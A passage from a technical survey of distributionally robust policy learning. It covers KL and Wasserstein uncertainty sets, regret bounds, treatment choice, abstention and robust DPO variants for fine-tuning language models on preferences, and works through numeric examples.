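The sampling scheme was tested on a synthetic three-level problem whose exact answer is about 0.607, with up to 64 branches at one level and 32 at the next. A full tree of that size has 2,048 scenarios, or paths through the levels. The multilevel estimate used 4.77 on average, and its bias is of the same order as the full tree's. With no limit on the number of branches, the estimate was unbiased but unstable, and in 4 of 10 runs it jumped when the scheme drew a very large tree.

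For learning, Şen and colleagues apply the same idea to gradients and prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches a near-stationary point using on the order of $\delta^{-4}$ scenarios. They cite earlier counts of $\delta^{-6}$ for plain sampling with two levels and $\delta^{-5}$ with variance reduction. Multilevel methods had already reached $\delta^{-4}$ for two levels, and the new result extends this to three or more levels. At $\delta=0.01$, going from $\delta^{-6}$ to $\delta^{-4}$ cuts the count from $10^{12}$ to $10^8$, ignoring constants.

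The theorem has several conditions:

- The parameters come from a convex set of limited size.
- Each nested function has limited slope and curvature, and its second derivatives do not change too abruptly.
- The innermost function and its gradient have enough finite moments.

The smoothed bandit problem meets the first condition only if the analyst caps $\lambda$. It also contains an exponential and a logarithm, whose slopes are unbounded in general. With bounded costs and a capped $\lambda$, the slopes are bounded, but the bounds grow exponentially with $\eta$. The $\delta^{-4}$ count therefore applies to a fixed amount of smoothing, as do the counts for the earlier algorithm.

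The method also assumes that the learner can sample any number of costs at any destination. This is possible with a simulator, but a hospital would have to sample from a fitted cost model, and faster sampling would not correct that model's errors.

Şen and colleagues tested multilevel estimates in experiments that included a distributionally robust contextual bandit. They report that these estimates needed significantly fewer scenarios than plain nested sampling to reach the same mean squared error.

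### Updating with each new observation

All these methods start from a fixed log. If records keep arriving, solving the whole problem again after each one takes a lot of computation. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee's online method instead makes one update per observation. It adds the new observation to the centre of the Wasserstein set, finds a nearly worst-case distribution for the current decision, and takes one subgradient step against that distribution. It returns the average of all its decisions.

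In the shop example, which had five possible demand levels, the average gap to the best robust decision across 200 simulated streams fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to about 0.000006 after 10,000. The gap was only slightly larger than when solving the full problem each time.

Even with one subgradient step per observation, the work per step can grow. Each step still involves the inner maximum, which finds the worst-case distribution, and the centre of the set gains a point whenever a previously unseen value arrives. With five demand levels, the centre never has more than five points, but with detailed patient records it could grow almost as fast as the logged data.

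The guarantee of Chen and colleagues also weakens in high dimensions. With squared distance and ten uncertain quantities, the gap after $n$ observations shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many observations. The method also requires the concave pieces described earlier, and the learner must be able to compute the loss of every decision after each observation. A hospital with a bandit log would first need to estimate costs for the actions not chosen.

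## Learning a policy against the worst case

The bounds so far judge a policy that someone has already chosen. Off-policy learning instead searches a policy class $\Pi$ for the policy with the lowest worst-case value. With separate sets for contexts and costs, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sup_{Q_X\in\,\mathcal U_{\varepsilon_x}(P_X)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,m(x,a)\Big),$$

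where $m(x,a)$ is the worst-case cost of action $a$ in context $x$. Write $V(\pi)$ for the worst-case value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its estimate from the log. The learner can minimise only $\hat V$, so the result depends on how well low estimates match low true values.

### From evaluation error to regret

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy in the class with the lowest true worst-case value $V$, and $\hat\pi$ the one with the lowest estimate $\hat V$. Shen and colleagues prove that $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ differs from $V(\pi^*)$ by at most $B$, their error bound for evaluating a single policy. If $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ is larger, the gap is at most $\hat V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^*)$, because $\hat\pi$ has the lowest estimate. If $\hat V(\hat\pi)$ is smaller, the gap is at most $V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\hat\pi)$, because $\pi^*$ has the lowest true value.

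The case where the estimate is too low needs some care. The evaluation theorem covers a policy chosen before anyone sees the data, but $\hat\pi$ is the policy that happened to look best on that data. An analyst who tries 1,000 equally bad policies on a small log and keeps the one with the lowest estimate will usually have kept an underestimate. The step is still valid here, because the proof of the evaluation theorem bounds the error by

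$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\le M\sum_x|\hat p(x)-p(x)|+\max_{x,a}|\hat m(x,a)-m(x,a)|,$$

where $M$ is the highest possible cost and $p(x)$ is the probability of context $x$. The policy does not appear on the right side. A log that gives good estimates of the context frequencies and the worst-case costs therefore evaluates every policy well at once.

The theorem compares two optimal values and does not directly say how good the learned policy is. Its regret follows from the same fact:

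$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi^*)=\big(V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big)+\big(\hat V(\hat\pi)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big)+\big(\hat V(\pi^*)-V(\pi^*)\big)\le 2B.$$

The middle difference is at most zero, and each of the others is at most $B$. If the gradient algorithm stops at a policy whose estimate is slightly above the minimum, that excess adds to the regret. Smoothing adds at most the amount by which it can lower an estimate.

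For the stroke data, $2B$ falls below $M$ only at about 13 million records, four times the number at which $B$ does.

The bound of Shen and colleagues does not depend on how many policies the class contains, which is convenient for large classes but makes the bound looser than necessary for small ones. With two actions there are $2^{|\mathcal X|}$ deterministic policies, so the complexity term $\kappa(\Pi)$ in the regret bound for joint KL sets can be as large as $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|\log 2}$. Both bounds then scale as $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/n}$. For a class of 1,000 policies, however, $\kappa(\Pi)$ is at most 2.6, while the bound of Shen and colleagues still contains $\sqrt{|\mathcal X|}$, which is about 100 for the stroke data.

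When the costs are known, the Wasserstein bound can improve for small policy classes too. For a single policy, the dimension-free argument gave an average error of at most 0.019 with 4,340 records and costs between 0 and 1. Adding McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far the error is likely to exceed its average, keeps the errors of all policies in a class of 1,000 below about 0.053 with 95% probability.

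### When robustness to contexts changes the choice

Suppose the class contains every possible policy. In each context, no policy can have a worst-case cost below $\min_a m(x,a)$, and the policy that always takes the action with the lowest $m(x,a)$ attains this minimum in every context. It therefore has the lowest average worst-case cost under every mix of contexts, including the worst one.

This holds for KL, Wasserstein and total variation sets and for any context radius. The context set changes the reported bound, but a learner with an unrestricted policy does not need it. Mu and colleagues assumed a misspecified policy class for this reason. The argument requires separate sets for contexts and costs. In a joint set, they share one radius, so the worst-case costs in one context depend on the policy's choices in the others.

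In practice, policies are usually restricted. Ward staff may need a rule short enough to remember, the law may forbid using some variables, or the new hospital may not record everything the trial did. A restricted policy may have to perform poorly in some contexts to perform well in others, and the best trade-off depends on how common each context is.

Suppose 70% of patients are alert and 30% are drowsy. Drug A is right for alert patients and drug B for drowsy ones. The loss is 0 for the right drug and 1 for the wrong one. The hospital must treat both groups alike, so it chooses a single probability $\theta$ of giving drug A. The expected loss is $1-\theta$ for an alert patient and $\theta$ for a drowsy one.

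Ordinary learning minimises $0.7(1-\theta)+0.3\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$, where everyone gets drug A. If the groups are one unit apart and the mix of patients can shift within a Wasserstein set of radius $\varepsilon$, the share of drowsy patients can rise by up to $\varepsilon$.

| Radius | Highest share of drowsy patients | Worst case, drug A for everyone | Worst case, even mixture |
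|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Above a radius of 0.2, the even mixture is the best policy. Its expected loss is 0.5 in both groups, so no change in the group mix can make it worse. In this example, a KL set leads to the same two policies, but the switch happens at a radius of 0.087, which is the KL divergence of an equal group mix from the training mix.

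The mixture is even because the two mistakes have the same loss. If giving drug A to a drowsy patient had a loss of 3 instead of 1, the robust policy for a large radius would give drug A to a quarter of patients, since both groups would then have an expected loss of 0.75.

Shen and colleagues note that an optimal robust policy need not be deterministic, because its worst-case value is not linear in the policy's parameters. The ordinary expected cost is linear in the treatment probabilities, so some deterministic policy always minimises it if the class places no other limits on those probabilities. The worst-case value is the largest of many linear functions, one for each mix of contexts, and its minimum can occur at probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The policy they learned from the stroke data randomises for one group of patients.

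If the mix of patients does not change, the even mixture has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for giving everyone drug A. The hospital would gain far more from a rule that depends on whether the patient is alert, which would have an expected loss of 0 under every mix. An analyst should therefore ask whether the restriction on the policy is necessary before choosing a context radius.

### Treatment choice when the costs shift

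Economists study a closely related problem called treatment choice, in which a government has trial results from one population and must decide whom to treat in another. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, by Daido Kido, assumes that the government knows the new population's contexts but not its outcomes, and that every context in the new population also occurs in the trial population.

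For each context, Kido puts a Wasserstein set around the joint distribution of the outcomes under all the treatments. The distance is unsquared. If the radius is $r$ and the highest possible cost is $M$, the worst-case cost of action $a$ is

$$\min\{\mu(x,a)+r,\ M\},$$

where $\mu(x,a)$ is its expected cost in the trial population. As with squared distance, the worst case adds the same amount everywhere, except where the limit $M$ leaves no room for the full increase.

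Kido then gives two conditions, either of which makes the ordinary policy robust as well. The first is that the policy class contains the rule that takes the lowest-cost action in every context. Adding the same $r$ to every cost and capping the results can create ties but cannot reverse the order of the actions, so this rule remains the best. The second is that no policy in the class reaches the limit $M$. Every policy's value then rises by exactly $r$, so the ranking stays the same even for a restricted class. Both results still hold if the contexts can also shift within a divergence-based set, provided the ordinary learner already guards against that shift.

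Kido's counterexample shows what happens when neither condition holds. The version below uses costs, with a maximum cost of 2 and a radius of 1.

| Group | Treated | Untreated | Worst case, treated | Worst case, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Women | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Treatment lowers the expected cost by 0.1 in both groups, but the policy class contains only two rules, treating only men and treating only women. If 60% of the population are men, the ordinary cost is 1.14 when men are treated and 1.16 when women are treated. The worst-case costs are 1.84 and 1.80 respectively, so the robust choice is to treat women. In the worst case, men reach the highest cost with or without treatment, so treating them makes no difference.

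Kido tested the method on two American welfare-to-work trials from the 1980s, with earnings over two years as the outcome. The San Diego trial, with 3,211 participants, supplied the outcomes for learning. The Arkansas trial, with 1,127 participants, supplied the contexts of the new population, and Kido used its outcomes only to evaluate the learned rules. The rules were decision trees of depth two that did not use sex or race.

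Kido tried radii of 1 to 10. The point estimates of earnings in Arkansas were at least as high under every robust rule as under the ordinary rule, and at a radius of 9 the improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence for the method, because one significant result among ten radii could be due to chance, and a government without Arkansas outcomes could not have known that 9 was a good choice.

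The robust rules can differ from the ordinary one only because earnings cannot fall below zero. If a person's expected earnings are below the radius with and without the programme, the worst case is zero either way, so that person does not affect the learned rule. The robust rules therefore concentrate on people with higher expected earnings, which may be the opposite of a welfare programme's purpose.

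KL sets for costs affect the choice of action more directly. If an action's cost is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its worst-case mean over a KL set of radius $\varepsilon$ is $\mu+s\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Suppose action A has mean cost 1.0 and standard deviation 2, while B has mean cost 1.2 and standard deviation 0.5. At a radius of 0.05, the worst-case means are 1.63 for A and 1.36 for B, so the robust choice is B. A Wasserstein set without a limit on costs adds the same amount to both means, so A remains the choice. Even for an unrestricted policy, the choice between KL and Wasserstein sets therefore matters for costs, though not for contexts.

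The right choice depends on why the costs are noisy. Preferring B makes sense if noisy costs suggest that the noisier action is sensitive to conditions that may change. If the noise comes from differences between patients that will be the same in the new hospital, using the KL set leads to a higher average cost with no benefit.

Adjaho and Christensen (2022) independently studied the same problem in *Externally Valid Treatment Choice*, with a differently shaped Wasserstein set. According to Kido, their results imply that the ordinary policy is already robust once it is adjusted to the new population's contexts, whereas Kido's set allows exceptions like the one above. Shen and colleagues note that the study covers choices between two actions and permits contexts that the old population lacked. Kido also reports that when both contexts and outcomes are uncertain, the worst-case value in that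 study cannot be identified without further assumptions, even with unlimited data from the old population.

### Randomising and abstaining

Kido considers only deterministic rules, but a randomized rule can have a lower worst-case cost because the set gives all treatments in a context one shared radius. Suppose two drugs have expected costs of 1.0 and 1.1, and the radius is 0.3. If the hospital always gives the first drug, that drug's cost can rise by the full 0.3, so the worst-case cost is 1.3. If the hospital tosses a coin for each patient, raising one drug's cost by 0.3 affects only half the patients, and the worst-case cost is $1.05+0.15=1.20$.

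Without a limit on costs, a coin toss is better whenever the radius exceeds the difference between the two expected costs, even if the policy is unrestricted. In the two-step set of Shen and colleagues, each drug has its own radius and both costs can rise at once, so a coin toss doesn't protect against the worst case in this way. Whether a robust learner should randomise between two similar treatments therefore depends on whether a larger rise in one treatment's cost limits how much the other's can rise.

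Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study policies that can prescribe treatment, no treatment, or abstention for each patient. Abstaining hands the decision to an expert or a safe default. They value it as a coin toss between treatment and no treatment, plus a fixed bonus $b$. Abstaining is therefore the best choice whenever the expected costs of treatment and no treatment differ by less than $2b$.

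They describe abstention as a hedge against small shifts in the data, and the two-drug example shows one reason why. The worst-case cost of a fixed drug is $\mu(x,a)+r$, and that of the coin toss is the average of the two expected costs plus $r/2$. Subtracting $r$ from both leaves a comparison of expected costs in which the coin toss's cost is lowered by $r/2$.

Their learner decides where to abstain by looking for disagreement:

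1. Split the log in half and find the policy with the best estimate on one half.
2. Collect the other policies in the class whose estimates are almost as good.
3. Change each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Use the other half of the log to choose among the changed policies.

With $d$ for the complexity of the class and $p_{\min}$ for the minimum logging probability, the regret is of order

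$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{b\,p_{\min}^2\,n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This shrinks like $1/n$ up to a logarithm, whereas policies that must always choose generally get $1/\sqrt n$ unless the analyst makes extra assumptions, such as a margin between the actions. The bonus replaces the margin, since close decisions are the ones on which the learner can abstain. The comparison is with the best policy that never abstains. If an abstention is worth only a coin toss, without the bonus, Sawarni and colleagues show that the regret returns to order $1/\sqrt n$.

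The faster rate may give a tighter bound only when the log is large. Ignoring constants, with $b=0.05$, $p_{\min}=0.2$, $d=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fast bound drops below the slow one only at about 380,000 records. The result also assumes that handing the decision to an expert is worth more than a coin toss, which depends on the expert.

### Fine-tuning language models from preferences

Fine-tuning a language model on logged human preferences is also off-policy learning. The prompt is the context, the response is the action, and the model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every response. An earlier version of the model is the logging policy and generates two responses to each prompt. An annotator marks the better one, so the log contains comparisons instead of costs.

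A widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the problem

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,c(x,a)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $c(x,a)$ is the unknown cost of a response and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)\exp(-c(x,a)/\beta)$, so the cost of a response can be read off from the policy, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO assumes that annotators prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the difference in cost. It then trains the model directly on each comparison of a preferred response $a^+$ with a rejected one $a^-$, using the loss

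$$-\log\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid x)}\Big).$$

The KL penalty in this problem keeps the policy's distribution over responses to each prompt close to the reference model's. A KL uncertainty set instead contains distributions over the data, which the learner does not control. The formulas look alike because both tilt a distribution exponentially, but the penalty tilts the reference model towards high-reward responses, while the worst case over a KL set tilts the data towards high-loss comparisons. Even a strong penalty therefore gives no guarantee for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'.

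In practice, though, an uncertainty set can also pull the model back towards the reference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first of two responses. DPO sets $\sigma(u)=0.7$, and with $\beta=0.1$ this multiplies the odds of the first response by about 4,800, relative to the reference model. If the share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, the worst case for this loss is 60%, and the factor is only 58. If the share could be as low as 50%, the best robust model leaves the odds unchanged. The model has no information about which kind of user it is answering, just as the hospital must treat alert and drowsy patients alike because it cannot tell them apart.

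### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) places one uncertainty set around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and preference labels. Its KL version, KLDPO, gives comparison $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\ell_i$ is its loss. Here $\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the KL dual, but the developer sets it directly instead of choosing a radius.

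At the start of training, when the model equals the reference, every comparison has a loss of $\log 2$ and therefore the same weight. Later the weights can become very uneven. If two losses differ by 0.1, the ratio of their weights is about 7 at $\tau=0.05$ and 500 million at $\tau=0.005$. Mislabelled comparisons tend to have high losses, so a small $\tau$ can make the model concentrate on annotators' mistakes.

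The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\nabla_z\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the record and not the model's parameters. If every record can move a little, with a root-mean-square distance of at most $\rho$, the loss rises fastest when each record moves along its own gradient, in proportion to the gradient's length. To first order, the increase is exactly the penalty. WDPO thus favours models whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly, and avoids searching for the worst destination of each record.

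The theorem behind this approximation applies to radii that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, the scale of sampling error. It does not show that the penalty approximates the worst case over a set large enough to include a different population of users.

Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated parameters of both robust versions converge at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ for models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation. Ordinary DPO converges at $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust versions, compared with four times as much for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

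The experiments tested the methods under three kinds of shift. In one, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear. As the evaluation preferences shifted towards anger, DPO got steadily worse, while both robust versions stayed stable. In another, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated on five scores, most of which were not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

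The largest experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated ten responses, and an automatic reward model picked the best and the worst to form a comparison. The evaluation used six public benchmarks, and higher scores are better. The table gives results for selected settings, which are $\tau=0.05$ and $\rho=0.01$ for the 1B model, $\tau=0.005$ and $\rho=0.005$ for the 3B model, and $\tau=0.01$ for the 8B model. The 1B model's DPO scores come from a run that stopped early to avoid overfitting.

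| Benchmark | 1B, DPO | 1B, KLDPO | 1B, WDPO | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 3B, WDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| BBH | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MATH | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
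| MUSR | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The large gains are in following instructions (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH), and most of the other differences are small. On multistep reasoning (MUSR), KLDPO lowered the score of the largest model from 0.44 to 0.36. Xu and colleagues did not run WDPO on that model because they had limited computing power.

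These scores are weak evidence about robustness to changed preferences. The benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, and nobody knows whether either uncertainty set contains the shift from the training comparisons to the benchmark questions. The table also omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so KLDPO may have done better partly by damaging the original model less. KLDPO's lead over WDPO does not show that KL sets are better here either, because $\tau=0.005$ and $\rho=0.005$ do not describe sets of comparable size.

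### Later robust methods for preferences

KLDPO can give a logged comparison more weight, but when each response pair appears only once in the log, it cannot reverse the preference to represent a new group of users who would have chosen the other response. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows for such reversals by separating shifts in the proportions of user groups, in the prompts within each group, and in the preferences for a given prompt and pair of responses. Each shift has its own Wasserstein set and radius. The nested worst case is taken over labels first and then prompts, as in contextual bandits, and finally over user groups.

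The ground cost for the labels is the probability of a flip. Flipping the label of a comparison with margin $u$ raises its logistic loss by exactly $u$, so allowing a flip probability of up to $\rho_s$ adds $\rho_s u$ to the worst-case loss when $u$ is positive. Without this term, training would increase the margin of a comparison that appears once in the log without limit. With $\rho_s=0.1$, the loss is lowest at $u=2.2$, where the model assigns the observed preference a probability of 90%.

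TPO perturbs the numerical vector that represents each prompt. The groups have no natural distances between them, so the Wasserstein distance over groups reduces to total variation, and training puts more weight on the groups with the highest losses. Jian and Yang keep the distribution of response pairs fixed because the pairs come from the log. Their parameter estimates converge at a rate of $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so a rare group can limit the guarantee for the whole model. They report results that match or beat ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions.

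*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and $\chi^2$ uncertainty sets to spans within a response and tests the resulting models on mathematics and coding under distribution shift. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* also covers a method by Melnyk and colleagues (2024) that uses optimal transport to move a model's distribution of rewards towards a target distribution, without considering a worst case.

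Choosing the ground cost is harder for text than for patients' ages. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the transport cost may not match how people judge similarity. The questions "Is it safe to take these two drugs together?" and "Is it safe to take these two drugs a day apart?" share most of their words and may have similar vectors, but their right answers can be opposite. A set that treats the two prompts as close would penalise a model for answering them differently.

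## Choosing the radius, and experiments comparing the two sets

If the radius is too small, the uncertainty set excludes the new environment and the bound may fail, but if it is too large, the bound may be too high to be useful even though it holds. KL and Wasserstein radii are also in different units. In the risk-score example, a KL radius of 0.049 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 both give a bound of 1.6. The result of any experiment comparing the two sets therefore depends on how the experimenter chose both radii.

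### Splitting the training data

One way to get a starting radius is to split the logged patients randomly into two halves and measure the distance between them. Shen and colleagues did this with the stroke data and got a Wasserstein distance of 0.03. The KL divergence between two such halves is usually infinite, because a context unique to one patient appears in only one half.

The Wasserstein distance between the two halves of the log is finite, but it measures sampling noise. Both halves come from the same population, so the distance shrinks towards zero as the log grows, however different the new hospital is. In the risk-score example, two halves of 2,170 patients each would typically be about 0.022 apart, while the new environment is 0.3 away. A radius of 0.022 gives a bound of 1.21, far below the true cost of 2.0. Shen and colleagues therefore treat 0.03 as a lower limit and recommend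 a larger radius to allow for a real shift, but the split does not show how much larger.

The figure of 0.03 may understate the noise. The full linear program was too large, so Shen and colleagues used only observed contexts and a subset of the context variables. Removing contexts that occur in neither half does not change the distance, and leaving out variables cannot increase it, because each variable adds a non-negative amount to the squared distance. Shen and colleagues instead describe the result as an upper bound on the full distance, since the restriction leaves fewer transport plans to choose from.

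Simulation can be used to choose a radius that covers sampling noise at a stated confidence level. *Exactly or Approximately Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation* (2025) ran 1,000 simulations, measured how far each sample's covariance matrix was from the true one, and used the 95th percentile of those distances as the radius. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) used the 90th percentile of the distance between the sample and the true distribution. These radii also account only for sampling noise, and computing them requires a simulation in which the true distribution is known.

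A hospital can learn more by splitting its records by year or by ward, because the distance between the parts then reflects real differences as well as noise.

### Distances between known environments

If an analyst has data from several environments, the distances between them suggest how far a new one might be. Blanchet and colleagues used this approach with data on 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities. In a randomised experiment before the August 2006 primary election, 10 in 18 voters received nothing, and 2 in 18 received each of four letters:

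- The "Civic" letter asked people to do their civic duty.
- The "Monitored" letter told them that researchers would observe whether they voted.
- The "Self History" letter listed the household's past voting.
- The "Neighbors" letter also listed the neighbours' voting and promised to tell them who voted this time.

Blanchet and colleagues gave each action a social cost, from 0.30 for sending nothing to 0.38 for the Neighbors letter. Each social cost is close to the share of people who voted under that action. The cost of an action for one person is its social cost, minus 1 if that person votes.

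To estimate a radius, they set aside a random 20% of the training cities and measured the KL divergence of those cities from the other 80%. The divergence splits into a context part and a cost part:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_X\|P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y\mid x}\|P_{Y\mid x}).$$

For the context part, they grouped birth years into five bands and household sizes into four, because some raw values occurred in only one set of cities and would have made the divergence infinite. They computed the divergence separately for demographic variables and past voting, then added the two, reasoning that the two groups of variables are only weakly correlated. For the cost part, they fitted a logistic regression to each set of cities and compared the predicted voting probabilities. They repeated the random split 100 times, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

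This estimate is probably too low for a single new city, and Blanchet and colleagues tested their policies on one city at a time. Grouping values can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Pooling cities lowers it too, because the divergence of a pool of 20 cities is at most the weighted average of their separate divergences, and the cities' peculiarities partly cancel.

For each of the 101 cities, they learned decision trees of depth three from the other 100 and used importance weighting to estimate the trees' costs in the omitted city. The ordinary policy had an average cost of −0.039. The robust policies had similar averages, and the one with a radius of 0.1 was slightly better. The table shows how costs varied across cities. The 95th percentile, for example, is the cost that only the worst 5% of cities exceeded.

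| Policy | Standard deviation | 80th percentile | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| KL, radius 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| KL, radius 0.3 | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.068 |
| KL, radius 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.068 |

The robust policies did better in the worst cities, but part of the improvement may come from how Blanchet and colleagues measured costs. At a radius of 0.4, their example tree sends nothing to almost everyone, because that action has the least variable outcome. Voters who received nothing have an importance weight of 1.8, while those who received a letter have a weight of 9. In a city with 500 voters, the standard error of the estimated cost would be about 0.03 for a policy that sends nothing and about 0.065 for one that always sends the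 Neighbors letter. The estimated cost of a policy that sends few letters will therefore vary less between cities, even if its true cost varies just as much.

Blanchet and colleagues also evaluated the policies' worst-case values at a fixed radius of 0.2 while varying the radius used in training. The worst-case value improved as the training radius rose to about 0.2 and changed little after that. In this application, robust training barely changed the ordinary value for training radii up to 0.4.

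The same procedure works with Wasserstein distance, which stays finite without grouping. The analyst would instead have to decide, for example, how many years of age count as much as one missed election.

### The loss one will accept if nothing changes

Without data from other environments, an analyst can choose the radius from the price of robustness. Blanchet and colleagues compare this price to an insurance premium. Let $\pi_\varepsilon$ be the policy with the lowest worst-case value $V_\varepsilon$ at radius $\varepsilon$, so that $V_0$ is the ordinary expected cost and $\pi_0$ here is the ordinary optimal policy, not the logging policy. Given a budget $b$, the analyst chooses the largest radius for which

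$$V_\varepsilon(\pi_\varepsilon)-V_0(\pi_0)\le b.$$

If the environment stays the same, the robust policy's loss is at most $b$ higher than the ordinary policy's, because its loss in that environment cannot exceed its worst-case loss.

The actual premium can be much smaller than the budget. For the hospital that must use one rule for alert and drowsy patients, the lowest worst-case cost at a Wasserstein radius of $\varepsilon$ is $0.3+\varepsilon$, up to a limit of 0.5. A budget of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.1, at which the best policy is still to give everyone drug A, so the premium is zero and the hospital gains no protection. With a budget of 0.2, every radius is acceptable, and at any radius above 0.2 the hospital switches to the even mixture, which raises its cost by the full 0.2 if nothing changes. An analyst who wants to limit the actual premium should instead compute $V_0(\pi_\varepsilon)-V_0(\pi_0)$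 at each radius.

A budget avoids the problem of units because it is an amount of cost. In the same example, a budget of 0.1 gives a KL radius of 0.023 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, and both sets allow the share of drowsy patients to rise from 30% to 40%. But the budget depends on how much cost the hospital can accept, not on how much the environment is likely to change. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius more of a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

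The budget method applies only to learning a policy. A hospital that wants to evaluate one fixed rule can instead find the largest radius at which the bound stays below the cost of current practice, and then judge whether a larger shift is plausible.

### A synthetic test with an outlier

Shen and colleagues also computed bounds for their 51-point example. Moving the training sample's last point from 10 to 12 left the KL divergence between the sample and the test distribution at 0.52 but raised the Wasserstein distance from 1.85 to 1.92. They used these exact distances as the radii before and after the move. The cost at $x$ is $x^2$, and the true cost under the test distribution was 35.58 in both cases.

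| Set | Last point | 80% of exact radius | Exact radius | 120% of exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 10 | 47.27 | 49.84 | 52.20 |
| KL | 12 | 49.86 | 53.07 | 56.09 |
| Wasserstein | 10 | 41.53 | 43.36 | 45.04 |
| Wasserstein | 12 | 41.82 | 43.72 | 45.49 |

This comparison is fair for one shift because the radii are exact, so each set is the smallest of its kind that contains the test distribution. Before the point moved, the KL bound exceeded the true cost by 40% and the Wasserstein bound exceeded it by 22%. Moving the point raised the KL bound by 3.23 and the Wasserstein bound by 0.36.

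The KL bound is sensitive to the outlier because it weights each point by $\exp(x^2/\lambda)$. The spacing of the KL bounds in the table implies that the best $\lambda$ is about 30 after the move, so raising the point's cost from 100 to 144 multiplies its weight relative to the others by about $e^{44/30}$, or 4.3. The Wasserstein bounds are all within about 0.05 of $(\sqrt{27.3}+\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$, the formula for a squared cost on a continuous scale when the sample's average cost is 27.3. Moving the outlier raised the Wasserstein bound by 0.36, and the formula attributes 0.34 of that to the recomputed radius, which grew from 1.85 to 1.92.

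The KL radius stays at 0.52 and Shen and colleagues report the same true cost after the last sample point moves from 10 to 12, so the test distribution must give that point zero probability. If the test distribution still had any probability at 10, where the sample now has none, its KL divergence from the sample would be infinite. If its probability had moved to 12 along with the sample's, the divergence would have stayed the same, but the true cost would have risen.

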